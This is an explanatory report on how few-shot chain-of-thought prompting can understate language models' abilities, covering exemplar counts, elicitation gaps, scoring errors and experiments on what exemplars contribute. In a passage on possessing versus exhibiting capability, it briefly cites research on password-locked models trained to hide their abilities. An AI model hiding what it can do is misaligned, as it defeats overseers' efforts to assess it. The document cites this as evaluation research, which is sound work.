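# Does few-shot chain-of-thought prompting underestimate what language models can do?

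## How few-shot chain-of-thought prompting works

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting tests a language model on problems that take several steps. The tester shows the model a few solved examples with the reasoning written out, adds a new question, and scores the model's answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), and developers still report scores from it in late 2026. Each solved example is called an exemplar, and the number of them is the exemplar count, k, so an "8-shot" test has k = 8. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer.

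A few-shot chain-of-thought score measures how well a model performed with one particular prompt. This may differ from what the model can do, though readers often treat the two as the same.

### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again, until an end marker appears or the output reaches a length limit. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Exemplars do not change the weights, so they affect the model's behaviour only while they are in the prompt. This effect is called in-context learning.

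Parameter counts are a rough measure of a model's size. Many large models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so developers quote both the total and the number used per token. For example, NVIDIA's Super model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token.

How a model responds to a prompt also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so when given only a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow requests. A reasoning model has been trained to write its own long chain of thought before it answers. This training usually uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model can be both instruction-tuned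 and a reasoning model. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes instruction-tuned models with a "thinking mode" that produces a reasoning trace before the answer.

Exemplars matter most for base models, because they convey the task without an instruction. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) holds that tests of base models must not require following instructions. For multiple-choice questions, it put five exemplars in the prompt and took the letter, A to D, that the model rated most probable. The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models has become less clear, though. *K2-Horizon* (2026) added instruction data before the end of the base model's training, and the model then followed instructions at rates its developers usually see only in fully post-trained models.

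### From prompt to score

Here is a short prompt with two exemplars that contain answers only, followed by a test question:

```
Problem: A shelf holds 4 boxes with 6 pens in each. Ravi takes 5 pens. How many pens are left?
Solution: The answer is 19.
```

Problem: Mara has 30 stamps. She gives away 12 and buys 7. How many stamps does she have now?
Solution: The answer is 25.

Problem: A ticket costs 9 euros. Ines buys 3 and pays with a 50-euro note. How much change does she get?
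Solution:
```

The likeliest continuation copies the pattern: "The answer is", then a number. The model has to arrive at that number with no room to write down the price of three tickets. The chain-of-thought version keeps the same questions and changes only the solutions:

```
Problem: A shelf holds 4 boxes with 6 pens in each. Ravi takes 5 pens. How many pens are left?
Solution: The shelf holds 4 × 6 = 24 pens. Ravi takes 5, and 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19.
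```

Problem: Mara has 30 stamps. She gives away 12 and buys 7. How many stamps does she have now?
Solution: After giving away 12, Mara has 30 − 12 = 18. She buys 7, and 18 + 7 = 25. The answer is 25.

Problem: A ticket costs 9 euros. Ines buys 3 and pays with a 50-euro note. How much change does she get?
Solution:
```

Now a good continuation is "Three tickets cost 3 × 9 = 27 euros, and 50 − 27 = 23. The answer is 23." Once the model has written 27, it computes the next tokens from text that includes that number. In *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, Wei and Zhou (2022) attribute the benefit to the model breaking a problem into intermediate steps and solving them one at a time. Longer problems also get more tokens, and so more computation.

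A base model often continues past 23 and writes a new "Problem:", so evaluation software commonly cuts the output at such a label. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) switched this rule off because the same labels can appear in the middle of a long reasoning trace. A program then applies an answer extraction rule to find the final answer. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses a simple version that takes the last number in the output and counts it as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. In the example, the program finds 23, which matches, and records a 1. Sound reasoning gets a 0 if it ends in a form the program cannot read. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

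Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting replaces the exemplars with an instruction to reason step by step, such as "Work through this in steps, then state the answer." Nobody has to write exemplars, and the model determines the style and length of its reasoning. But the model must follow the instruction, which is difficult for many base models.

Adding examples with written-out reasoning to a chain-of-thought prompt does not always raise scores, even within one family of 2026 models. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares chain-of-thought prompts with and without such examples on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. Gemma 4 E4B scored 73.9% with the examples and 64.3% without them, while the smaller Gemma 4 E2B scored 51.7% with them and 56.3% without. With only 238 questions, each score is uncertain by about six points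 either way, so the smaller model's lower score with examples could be due to chance.

### One answer or many

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so in principle it gives the same answer to a question every time. Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs produce different chains of thought and sometimes different answers.

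A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the sampling is. The model assigns each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ, and the probability of that token is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all candidates j. If two tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25% at T = 1, they have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Testers usually estimate it by averaging over many samples, 32 in several of NVIDIA's tests. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To avoid confusion with the number of exemplars, this report replaces k with the actual number of samples, as in pass@8.

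If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it solves it at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10%, that is 57% in 8 tries and 97% in 32. The average over a benchmark, called pass@n, depends on how the successes are spread across problems. One model might solve every problem with 10% probability on each try, while another always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but pass@8 is 57% for the first model and still 10% for the second.

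### The benchmarks that recur

Most of the evidence on few-shot scores comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, like the ticket question but usually with more steps. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) gives its size as 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions.
- **MATH** has 12,500 harder problems from school mathematics competitions.
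- **MATH-500** is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, which developers often use in place of a larger test set.
- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 problems a year with whole-number answers. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so testers usually average over many samples.

### Where the eight exemplars came from

Wei and colleagues tested language models on five arithmetic benchmarks. Most of these had no training questions to use as exemplars, so the researchers wrote eight of their own, with reasoning, and did not tune the wording. They put the same eight before every question in GSM8K and three sets of mostly easier word problems. For the fifth benchmark, AQuA, which is multiple choice, they used four exemplars from its training set. The number of exemplars differed for other kinds of task, such as six for a robot-planning test and ten for two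 small reasoning tasks.

The prompts did not change from model to model either. The GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM families, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 and the code model Codex all received the same text, at sizes from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters, and all answered by greedy decoding. On GSM8K the largest, PaLM 540B, went from 17.9% with answers-only exemplars to 56.9% with reasoning, while the smallest models gained nothing. (DeepSeek's latest base model reaches 93.0% with eight exemplars.)

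Wei and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used eight exemplars because the input could hold only 1,024 tokens. They varied the number for one model, LaMDA 137B, on five datasets, and found that exemplars with reasoning still outperformed exemplars with answers alone. This supports the method, but they did not search for the number at which each model does best, and they did not vary the number for the other models.

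Prompts with the same eight questions can still differ in how the reasoning is written, and this affects the score. When other members of the team rewrote the reasoning, LaMDA 137B's GSM8K score rose from 14.3% to 15.5% with one rewrite and 17.6% with another. A deliberately terse version lowered it to 11.1%.

### Exemplar counts in 2026

Some developers still use eight exemplars, although the 1,024-token limit is long gone. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) accepts a million tokens, but DeepSeek tests its base version on GSM8K with eight exemplars. It uses the same setting for two related models, one half the size and the other nearly three times as large. NVIDIA also uses eight exemplars for GSM8K in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), where it applies one setting to base models from five developers.

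*Limite 1B* (2026) and *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) test very small models in a similar way. Yandex departs further from the custom in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), using five exemplars for most tests and one for code. The table gives the exemplar counts for base models. A dash means the developers' main comparison omits the benchmark.

| Report | Parameters of the developer's own base models | GSM8K | MATH or MATH-500 |
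|---|---|---|---|
| *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* | 0.3 billion | 4 | 4 |
| *Limite 1B* | 1 billion | 8 | 4 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 30 and 120 billion | 8 | 4 |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | 80 billion | – | 5 |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 120 billion | 8 | 4 |
| *K2-Horizon* | 375 billion (largest) | 0 | – |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 8 | 4 |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 284 billion to 1.6 trillion | 8 | 4 |

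Evaluations commonly use eight exemplars for GSM8K and four for MATH, on models ranging from one billion to more than a trillion parameters. The practice extends beyond base models, and *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* uses the eight-exemplar GSM8K prompt on models with their reasoning mode switched on. Evaluations with the same number of exemplars can still use different ones. Limite's eight for GSM8K, for example, are in the style of MATH problems, and its developers suspect that they suit GSM8K poorly.

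Yandex says exemplars can limit how long a model reasons, so it uses none on its hardest tests, including AIME. It samples many answers and reports pass@8 or pass@32. This setting does not suit every model either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored close to zero, and Yandex left it out of the table.

Some base models appear in more than one of these reports, which gives a rough idea of how much the protocol matters. On MATH with four exemplars, NVIDIA measured 84.8% for its Nemotron 3 Super and 50.4% for GLM-4.5-Air, and DeepSeek measured 57.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yandex ran all three on MATH-500 with five exemplars with longer reasoning. Nemotron 3 Super again scored 84.8%, but GLM-4.5-Air rose to 60.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 80.7%. The gap between Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek-V4-Flash shrank from 27 points to 4.

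We can't attribute this result to the number of exemplars, because the test questions, the length of the reasoning and the grading method also changed. Still, a protocol that doesn't seem to lower one model's score may lower another's by more than 20 points. Wei and colleagues concluded in 2022 that answers-only prompting gives only a "lower bound" on what large models can do. The same may be true of their own eight-exemplar prompts, since one small, fixed number of exemplars may not show what every model can do.

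## What it means to underestimate a model's capability

A test underestimates a language model when its score is too low compared with what people usually call the model's capability. Nobody can determine that capability from the model's weights, so testers can only run the model in other ways and see whether it does better. The claim that few-shot prompting underestimates a model therefore compares it with other ways of testing the same model, and the claim is vague until someone specifies them.

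### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show an ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several methods. They include prompting the model to break a task down, giving it tools such as a Python interpreter, picking the best of many answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20.

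Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting is one elicitation method. Let A(m, e) be the average accuracy of model m under method e over all the questions a task could contain, where e covers the prompt, the sampling settings and any limits on length or number of tries. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) points out that a benchmark only estimates this average from the sample of questions it contains.

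Now take a stated set E of methods, which includes e. The elicitation gap of e is the best accuracy that any method in the set reaches, minus the accuracy under e:

G(m, e) = max { A(m, e′) : e′ in E } − A(m, e)

Method e underestimates the model relative to E if this gap is above zero. The gap can't be negative, because e is in E. Adding methods to E can raise the maximum but not lower it, so the gap for any larger set that contains E is at least as large.

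Wei and colleagues tried rewritten prompts on LaMDA 137B, and their results give a small worked example. The table covers GSM8K and two other tasks, using reasoning written by three people, labeled annotators A, B and C. SVAMP is a set of easier word problems. In the coin-flip task, the model has to say whether a coin still shows heads after some people flip it and others don't.

| Exemplars for LaMDA 137B | GSM8K | SVAMP | Coin flips |
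|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 49.0% |
| Annotator A (the standard prompt) | 14.3% | 36.7% | 99.6% |
| Annotator B | 15.5% | 35.2% | 77.5% |
| Annotator C | 17.6% | 37.5% | 71.4% |
| Annotator A, terse | 11.1% | 38.7% | – |

If E consists of these five prompts, the standard prompt has a gap of 3.3 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on SVAMP and none on coin flips. The terse prompt has the largest gap of the four reasoning prompts on GSM8K, 6.5 points, but no gap on SVAMP, where it did best. Annotator C's reasoning scored highest of the four on GSM8K but lowest of the three on coin flips. The gap therefore depends on the combination of model, method and task, and a prompt that worked well on one benchmark may do badly on another.

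The size of the gap depends on the choice of E as well as on the measurements. When Wei and colleagues passed the equations in LaMDA's reasoning to a calculator program, the model scored 17.8% on GSM8K with the standard exemplars. If E allows calculators, the gap for the standard prompt grows from 3.3 to at least 3.5 points. Whether E should allow them depends on what the tester wants to know.

### Why capability needs a set of methods and a budget

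If E contained every possible prompt, it would include one with the answer key. Any model that can copy text would score 100% with that prompt, so all such models would have the same capability. If E contained only the standard eight-exemplar prompt, every gap would be zero by definition. Useful sets lie between these extremes. A company that wants to know what its customers will experience might include only plain prompts, while an institute worried about misuse would include any method a determined attacker could use.

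The token budget matters for the same reason, since a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a test with a tight token limit to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance, on difficult benchmarks and found large gains on several of them. On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of compute, which replaces the single number A(m, e) with a curve.

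In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) list more factors that affect a score: the model, the protocol, the tasks, the information available to the model, its environment, the software around it and the budget. They treat the resulting success rate as an estimate for that configuration, not as an intrinsic property of the model.

Burden would object to calling a best score a "capability". In his terms, a score is performance, and a capability is an underlying factor that explains performance, such as the size of the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. Adding easy questions to a test would change a system's accuracy but not its capability in this sense. This distinction seems right, but testers still need to name a method because they have to infer the capability from scores, and a poor prompt that lowers the scores will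 also lower the inferred capability.

### Noise and scoring errors

Two methods can get different scores by chance, even if neither is better. A benchmark with n questions estimates a true accuracy p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of p. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a model with a true accuracy of 15% will usually score between 13% and 17%. The 1.2-point difference between annotators A and B on GSM8K may therefore be due to chance, but the 6.5-point difference between the terse prompt and annotator C's is far too large to be. Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. On 30 AIME problems, with one try at each, a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score 35% or 65%.

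Scores also vary with the choice of exemplars. HELM, a large benchmark suite from Stanford, averages each task's scores over three sets of exemplars. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) resampled HELM's questions and found that models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places, even with the full number of questions.

Whether the effect of the choice of exemplars counts as noise depends on how the tester defines the method e. If e means "eight exemplars drawn at random", averaging over many draws removes that effect. If e means "these eight exemplars", a model poorly suited to them is at a disadvantage on every question, and adding more questions won't correct it. Most evaluations with a fixed prompt use the second definition.

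A scoring error is a different problem: the model gives the right answer, but the program fails to record it. A probable example comes from *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), which reports that a change of prompt template cut answer accuracy from 26–46% to 0–11%. With the new template, three models from different developers also got exactly the same value on another measure, which would be unlikely if that value reflected the models themselves. The paper attributes most of the drop in accuracy to a failure in reading out the answers. Repairing the program would raise the scores without eliciting anything new from the models, so it makes sense to fix the scoring first and then apply the same scoring rule to every method in E.

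It isn't always clear whether a rule is part of the scoring or part of the method. Yang and colleagues had five models write three programs for each coding task and then choose one to submit. When a model failed to return a usable choice, they counted the task as failed, and on average the method scored 8.6 points below a single attempt. They then changed this rule to submit the first available program whenever the choice failed. With the same programs and choices, the method scored 3.6 points above a single attempt.

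### Revealing an ability and teaching one

Exemplars can also raise a score by giving the model something it lacked. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't provide the capability. Their example is translating single French words into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

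*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) measures what a prompt contributes by comparing how hard an output is to get with and without it. For a model that answers immediately, the prompt's value in bits is the base-two logarithm of P(output with the prompt) / P(output without it). If a hint raises the chance of a correct proof from 1% to 8%, it is worth 3 bits, and a model without the hint would need about eight times as many tries. For a model that thinks first, Pass compares the typical number of tokens needed with and without the prompt, which allows for the model making up for a missing hint by thinking longer.

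Pass also considers a prompt that contains a random string, which the model then repeats. For 20 random letters, the prompt is worth about 94 bits, and a model without it would need on the order of 10²⁸ guesses. Pass uses the example to show that a prompt can have a high value even when the output is worthless, but it also helps clarify when a prompt teaches the model. A prompt reveals an ability if the model could have reached the answer by itself with a few more tries, and supplies the answer if no realistic amount of extra effort would have been enough. There is no sharp boundary between the two.

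*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests its elicitation method, which uses no labelled examples, on a made-up rule that a poem is better if it mentions the word "sun". The researchers asked Llama 70B to judge which poem in a pair was better, without telling it the rule. Only one poem in each pair mentioned the word. The method did no better than guessing, as they had expected.

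Suppose a tester now adds eight exemplars that follow the rule, and accuracy rises from 50% to 95%. (These numbers are invented.) The model could already recognise the word "sun" and could evidently infer a rule from examples, but without the exemplars it had no way of knowing this particular rule. If the task is to judge poems by an undisclosed preference, the lower score didn't underestimate the model's ability, and the 45-point gain is not an elicitation gap. If the task is instead to work out a rule from eight cases and apply it, the exemplars are part of the question, and a test without them doesn't measure that ability.

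A tester can check what the exemplars contributed by removing them and stating the rule in the instructions instead. If the model still scores 95%, the exemplars supplied little more than the rule. If it scores only 70%, they must also have helped the model apply the rule, and that part of the gain is elicitation.

GSM8K is easier to classify because eight solved word problems contain no fact that a ninth depends on. The coin-flip task is less clear. Its exemplars count the flips and check whether the number is odd, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the model a complete solution, which it only has to repeat with new names. But the question contains everything needed to find that procedure, so it seems fairer to treat the gain as mostly revealing a capability the model already had. Someone who counts a solution procedure as part of the capability could reasonably disagree.

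### Why failure proves less than success

In preliminary experiments, Wei and colleagues tried to get a language model to reverse a list of five items. Despite their best attempts, two co-authors could not write exemplars that got the model to solve the task, but a third wrote reasoning that let it solve the task perfectly. If the third hadn't tried, the team would have had fairly good grounds for concluding, wrongly, that the model couldn't reverse a list.

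The asymmetry follows from the definition of possessing a capability. One reasonable prompt that works shows that a model has an ability, but a tester can't show that it lacks the ability without ruling out every reasonable prompt, and there are too many to try. Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained models to hide abilities, make the same point about prompts that are hard to find.

Failed prompts are some evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a fraction q of reasonable prompts would work, and a tester tries n of them at random, all n fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When a third of these prompts work, two random attempts will both fail 44% of the time, so two failures are very weak evidence. After 30 failures, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such prompts work. But people who write prompts tend to have similar ideas, so 30 failures by one team are weaker evidence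 than 30 failures drawn at random, and a rare prompt that works could still exist.

A correct answer is evidence of capability only if it didn't come from luck or from training data that included the test. Guessing gets half of coin-flip questions right, while a random ordering of five items is correct only once in 120 times. When Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K answers from LaMDA 137B, they found at most two reached through faulty reasoning, but they warn that faulty reasoning is much more likely to produce correct answers on multiple-choice questions.

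A success also proves the ability only at the difficulty tested. When asked for the last letters of the words in a name, PaLM 540B was almost always right if the name had two words, like those in its exemplars. It scored 94.8% with three words and 63.0% with four.

### When a gap changes the ranking

Many readers use benchmark scores only to compare models. For them, underestimation matters if it affects some models more than others. In the following made-up example, model X scores five points higher than model Y with a fixed prompt.

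| | Fixed prompt | Best method, if the gaps are equal | Best method, if the gaps differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model Y | 55% | 65% | 75% |

Suppose model X leads model Y by 5 points under the fixed prompt. If the prompt underestimates both models by 10 points, X is still ahead by 5. If it underestimates X by 5 points and Y by 20, Y is ahead by 10. In general, the order reverses when Y's gap exceeds X's by more than X's lead. A ranking is therefore less reliable when the lead is small or the models respond very differently to the prompt.

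There are reasons to expect some models to be underestimated more than others. A model that scores 99% can be underestimated by at most one point. Model size can also matter. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two measures of grammatical knowledge, one based on the probabilities a model assigns and one based on asking it questions. In the best-resourced group of languages, the two measures differed by 47 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and by 7 points for the 27-billion-parameter one. A tester who only asked questions would have underestimated the small model far more. These results are about grammar rather than reasoning, so they don't show how large the differences are on GSM8K.

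The bias can also be larger for stronger models. McFadyen and colleagues tested successive releases from two developers, from May 2025 to March 2026, and found that the newer ones usually reached higher scores at large budgets. Testing at a fixed small budget may therefore understate progress by a growing amount.

### Can the best of many prompts overstate a model?

Critics can object that measurements of the elicitation gap are biased upwards because the gap is defined by a maximum. For example, ten prompts might each have a true accuracy of 50%. On a test with 100 questions, each score would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, and if the chance errors are unrelated, the highest of the ten scores would be about 58% on average. The tester would then report a gap of 8 points over a typical prompt when the true gap is zero. With 1,319 questions, the same procedure would still add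 about 2 points.

The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. Luck on the first set then doesn't raise the score, so the winning prompt in the example averages 50% on the new questions. When the prompts do differ in quality, the tester will sometimes pick one that is not quite the best, and the result will be slightly too low, so a gap measured this way is a cautious estimate. Comparisons between models also require the same amount of searching for each, because a developer who tries 100 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's will find a difference even if the models are equally capable.

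Using separate data does not prevent the mistake of picking the best prompt for each question after seeing the answers. If two prompts solve opposite halves of the questions, giving credit when either succeeds yields 100%, but a user without the answer key would not know which answer to trust. Yang and colleagues express final accuracy as the chance that at least one candidate answer is correct, multiplied by the chance of then selecting a correct one. They treat the first factor as a ceiling that users can't reach without a good way of selecting answers. A set E should contain only methods that could run without the answer key, or the tester should report the ceiling separately.

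Some critics may also say that ordinary users don't search for prompts, so the best prompt shows what only an unusual user would get. That is a fair reason to choose a smaller E, but it doesn't make the score under the standard prompt a measure of what the model can do.

### The argument for a fixed number of exemplars

Using eight exemplars for every model is convenient and treats the models alike in one sense. But anyone who reads the scores as a fair measure of capability has to accept something like the following five premises.

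1. The answer that the program scores is the answer that the model gave.
2. The exemplars don't hold the model back. It would not do better with none, or with reasoning in a different style.
3. The exemplar count, k, is past the point where more exemplars would help.
4. All of this is true for models of every size.
5. It is also true in every model family.

If all five are correct, no other exemplar count would raise any model's score by much. The in-context learning curve, which plots accuracy against exemplar count, would be roughly flat beyond k for each model. Each score would be the best for this type of prompt but not necessarily the best the model can do, because better wording, repeated sampling or fine-tuning might still reveal more capability.

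If the third premise is false, an absolute claim such as "this model solves 60% of these problems at most" does not hold. The ranking of models can still be correct if all their scores are too low by about the same amount. But if the premise is true for large models and false for small ones, or true in one family and false in another, the ranking may be wrong too.

The 2022 experiments don't settle this because they varied the number of exemplars for only one model. Wei and colleagues also noticed that small models often gave no final answer that a program could read, because they repeated themselves or never reached an answer. This makes it hard to test the first two premises separately. Exemplars show a model both how to reason and how to finish with "The answer is" and a number, and either could raise its score.

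## Do exemplars supply reasoning or only an answer format?

A tester can separate exemplars' effect on reasoning from their effect on answer format by rescoring the same outputs with a program that reads every answer correctly. The model should still score higher with exemplars if they improve its reasoning, but the advantage should disappear if they only show it how to present its answer.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues made this comparison in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025, last revised January 2026), using the full GSM8K test set and the 5,000 MATH test questions. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Ministral 8B. They also tested the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, contained the instruction "Please reason step by step, and put your final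 answer within \boxed{}." (`\boxed{}` is a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around the answer.) The study therefore measures what exemplars add when a model has already been told to reason.

### How a correct answer scores zero

For GSM8K, the evaluation software that Cheng and colleagues started from takes the last number in the output as the model's answer. Consider again the question about three tickets at 9 euros each and a 50-euro note. Without exemplars, a model might write: "Three tickets cost 3 × 9 = 27 euros, and 50 − 27 = 23. Ines gets `\boxed{23}` euros back from her 50-euro note." The program then does the following:

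1. It lists the numbers in the output: 3, 9, 27, 50, 27, 23, 23, 50.
2. It takes the last one, 50.
3. It compares 50 with the reference answer, 23, and records a 0.

In a real case from the study, the model put the correct answer, 6, in the box and the program extracted 12.

Exemplars happen to prevent this error. Cheng and colleagues used the eight exemplars from the 2022 experiments, whose solutions all end with "So the answer is" and a boxed number. A model that copies this pattern stops there, so the last number in its output is its answer. Its score can therefore rise even if it solves no more problems.

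The fix is to read the number inside the box. Few-shot scores were consistently higher than zero-shot scores under the old rule, but after the fix the zero-shot scores rose above all the others.

This first comparison has a flaw, because Cheng and colleagues repaired the scoring only for the zero-shot outputs. Let Z and F be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly without and with exemplars, and let m_Z and m_F be the shares that it answers correctly but the program misses. Leaving aside wrong answers that the program happens to mark correct, the recorded gain from exemplars is

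(F − m_F) − (Z − m_Z) = (F − Z) + (m_Z − m_F)

The first bracket on the right is the change in correct answers, and the second is the reduction in correct answers that the program misses. Suppose a model solves 88% of the questions without exemplars, but the program misses 25 percentage points of these, so the recorded score is 63%. With exemplars, the model solves 86% and the program misses 1 point, so the recorded score is 85%. Exemplars then raise the recorded score by 22 points even though they lower the share of questions the model solves by 2 points.

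Repairing the rule only for zero-shot prompts removes m_Z but leaves m_F, so the comparison favours zero-shot prompting. Cheng and colleagues later applied the repaired rule to both kinds of prompt, so the results of those experiments are better evidence about F − Z.

### Choosing better exemplars

The eight fixed exemplars might simply have been a poor choice. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had found that exemplars drawn at random from GSM8K's training questions worked about as well as their own, but more careful selection could still help. Cheng and colleagues drew eight exemplars from each benchmark's training set in seven ways:

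- Random selection leaves the choice to chance.
- TopK takes the training questions most similar to the test question.
- Complexity-based selection prefers solutions with more steps.
- Fast-Votek aims for a diverse set.
- DPP rates whole sets with a determinant that is larger when the exemplars are more varied and representative.
- MMR adds exemplars one at a time, each relevant to the test question but unlike those already in the set.
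- EXPLORA compares whole sets without relying on the model's confidence in its answers.

For most models, results on both benchmarks were about the same as with zero-shot prompting, or worse. Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of exemplars for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. On GSM8K, complexity-based selection with four or six exemplars beat zero-shot prompting by about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions, which is well within chance. On MATH, nearly every combination of method and count scored below zero-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting therefore somewhat underestimated what these two models could do on MATH, the harder benchmark, and choosing exemplars more carefully did not fix this.

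Textbook-style solutions may be too simple to help a model that can already produce better reasoning. To test this, the team used solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The R1 solutions are long and include expressions of doubt and rechecking, so the prompts held at most four of them. The new exemplars generally did better than the standard eight. In a few cases they also beat zero-shot prompting, such as when Qwen2.5 72B was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH. But they had no consistent advantage over zero-shot prompting, and the models did not adopt R1's self-checking.

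### Blanking out parts of the exemplars

Cheng and colleagues tested what exemplars convey by replacing progressively more of the eight GSM8K exemplars with the filler "xxx".

| Version of the exemplars | Question | Reasoning | "So the answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | kept | kept |
| Replace_Q | filler | kept | kept |
| Replace_QA | filler | filler | kept |
| Replace_All | filler | filler | filler |

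Scores fell as filler replaced more of each exemplar. When filler replaced everything, scores returned to the zero-shot level, but exemplars that kept only the answer phrase still helped. That phrase alone can't teach a model to solve word problems, so this part of the benefit must come from the format.

However, the team scored this experiment with the old last-number rule. The results therefore can't show whether scores dropped from Replace_Q to Replace_QA because models lost useful reasoning or because they ended their answers less neatly without a complete solution to copy.

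A second experiment corrupted the exemplars' solutions but kept their questions and the instruction intact. The team replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. They did this to the standard exemplars and to those from Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, and tested Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. In most cases accuracy barely changed, even though no model could learn a method from solutions like the shuffled R1 one that begins "they Kalinda is 6 pieces a read they if then".

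This is fairly good evidence that these models were not taking their solution methods from the exemplars. But intact exemplars had hardly helped them, so damaging the exemplars could remove little benefit. The same experiment would be more informative with a model that gains ten points from exemplars after the scoring is corrected.

### Do strong models ignore exemplars?

Cheng and colleagues conclude from these results that models "tend to ignore the exemplars and focus primarily on the instructions". They support this with plots of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. The main plot, for Qwen2.5 7B on one randomly chosen GSM8K question, shows little attention to the exemplar tokens.

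Such attention plots are weak evidence. The main one covers a single attention head in the final layer, and the model could have taken in information from the exemplars in earlier layers. Small weights also add up. If 800 exemplar tokens each receive 0.05% of the attention, together they receive 40%.

The study's own results also fit poorly with the claim that models "ignore" exemplars. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, so its accuracy was about 86% either way. But only 91 questions were wrong both times. Adding exemplars corrected 92 wrong answers and made 91 right answers wrong, which together account for 14% of the test. Because the models used greedy decoding, one that ignored the exemplars should have given nearly the same answers both times.

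Even a meaningless change to a prompt can alter a long chain of thought, so the changed answers don't show that Llama learned anything from the exemplars. They do show that averages can be similar even when many individual answers differ. With 183 answers changing, chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference in either direction, so the comparison could miss a real benefit smaller than that.

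Wrong exemplars also test whether a model uses its exemplars, because a model that ignores them can't be misled by them. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) suggests a rule of thumb that if one flawed exemplar raises accuracy compared with using none, it is helping the model recognise the task, and adding more may help further. By the same rule, if one flawed exemplar lowers accuracy, adding more will lower it further.

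*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that a few exemplars with false answers or false reasoning made little difference, but 40 of them cut accuracy by nearly half. So the content of exemplars can affect a model when there are 40 of them, even if it appears to have no effect when there are eight. On coin-flip questions, false answers reduced accuracy the most, while false reasoning had little effect, perhaps because only two answers are possible.

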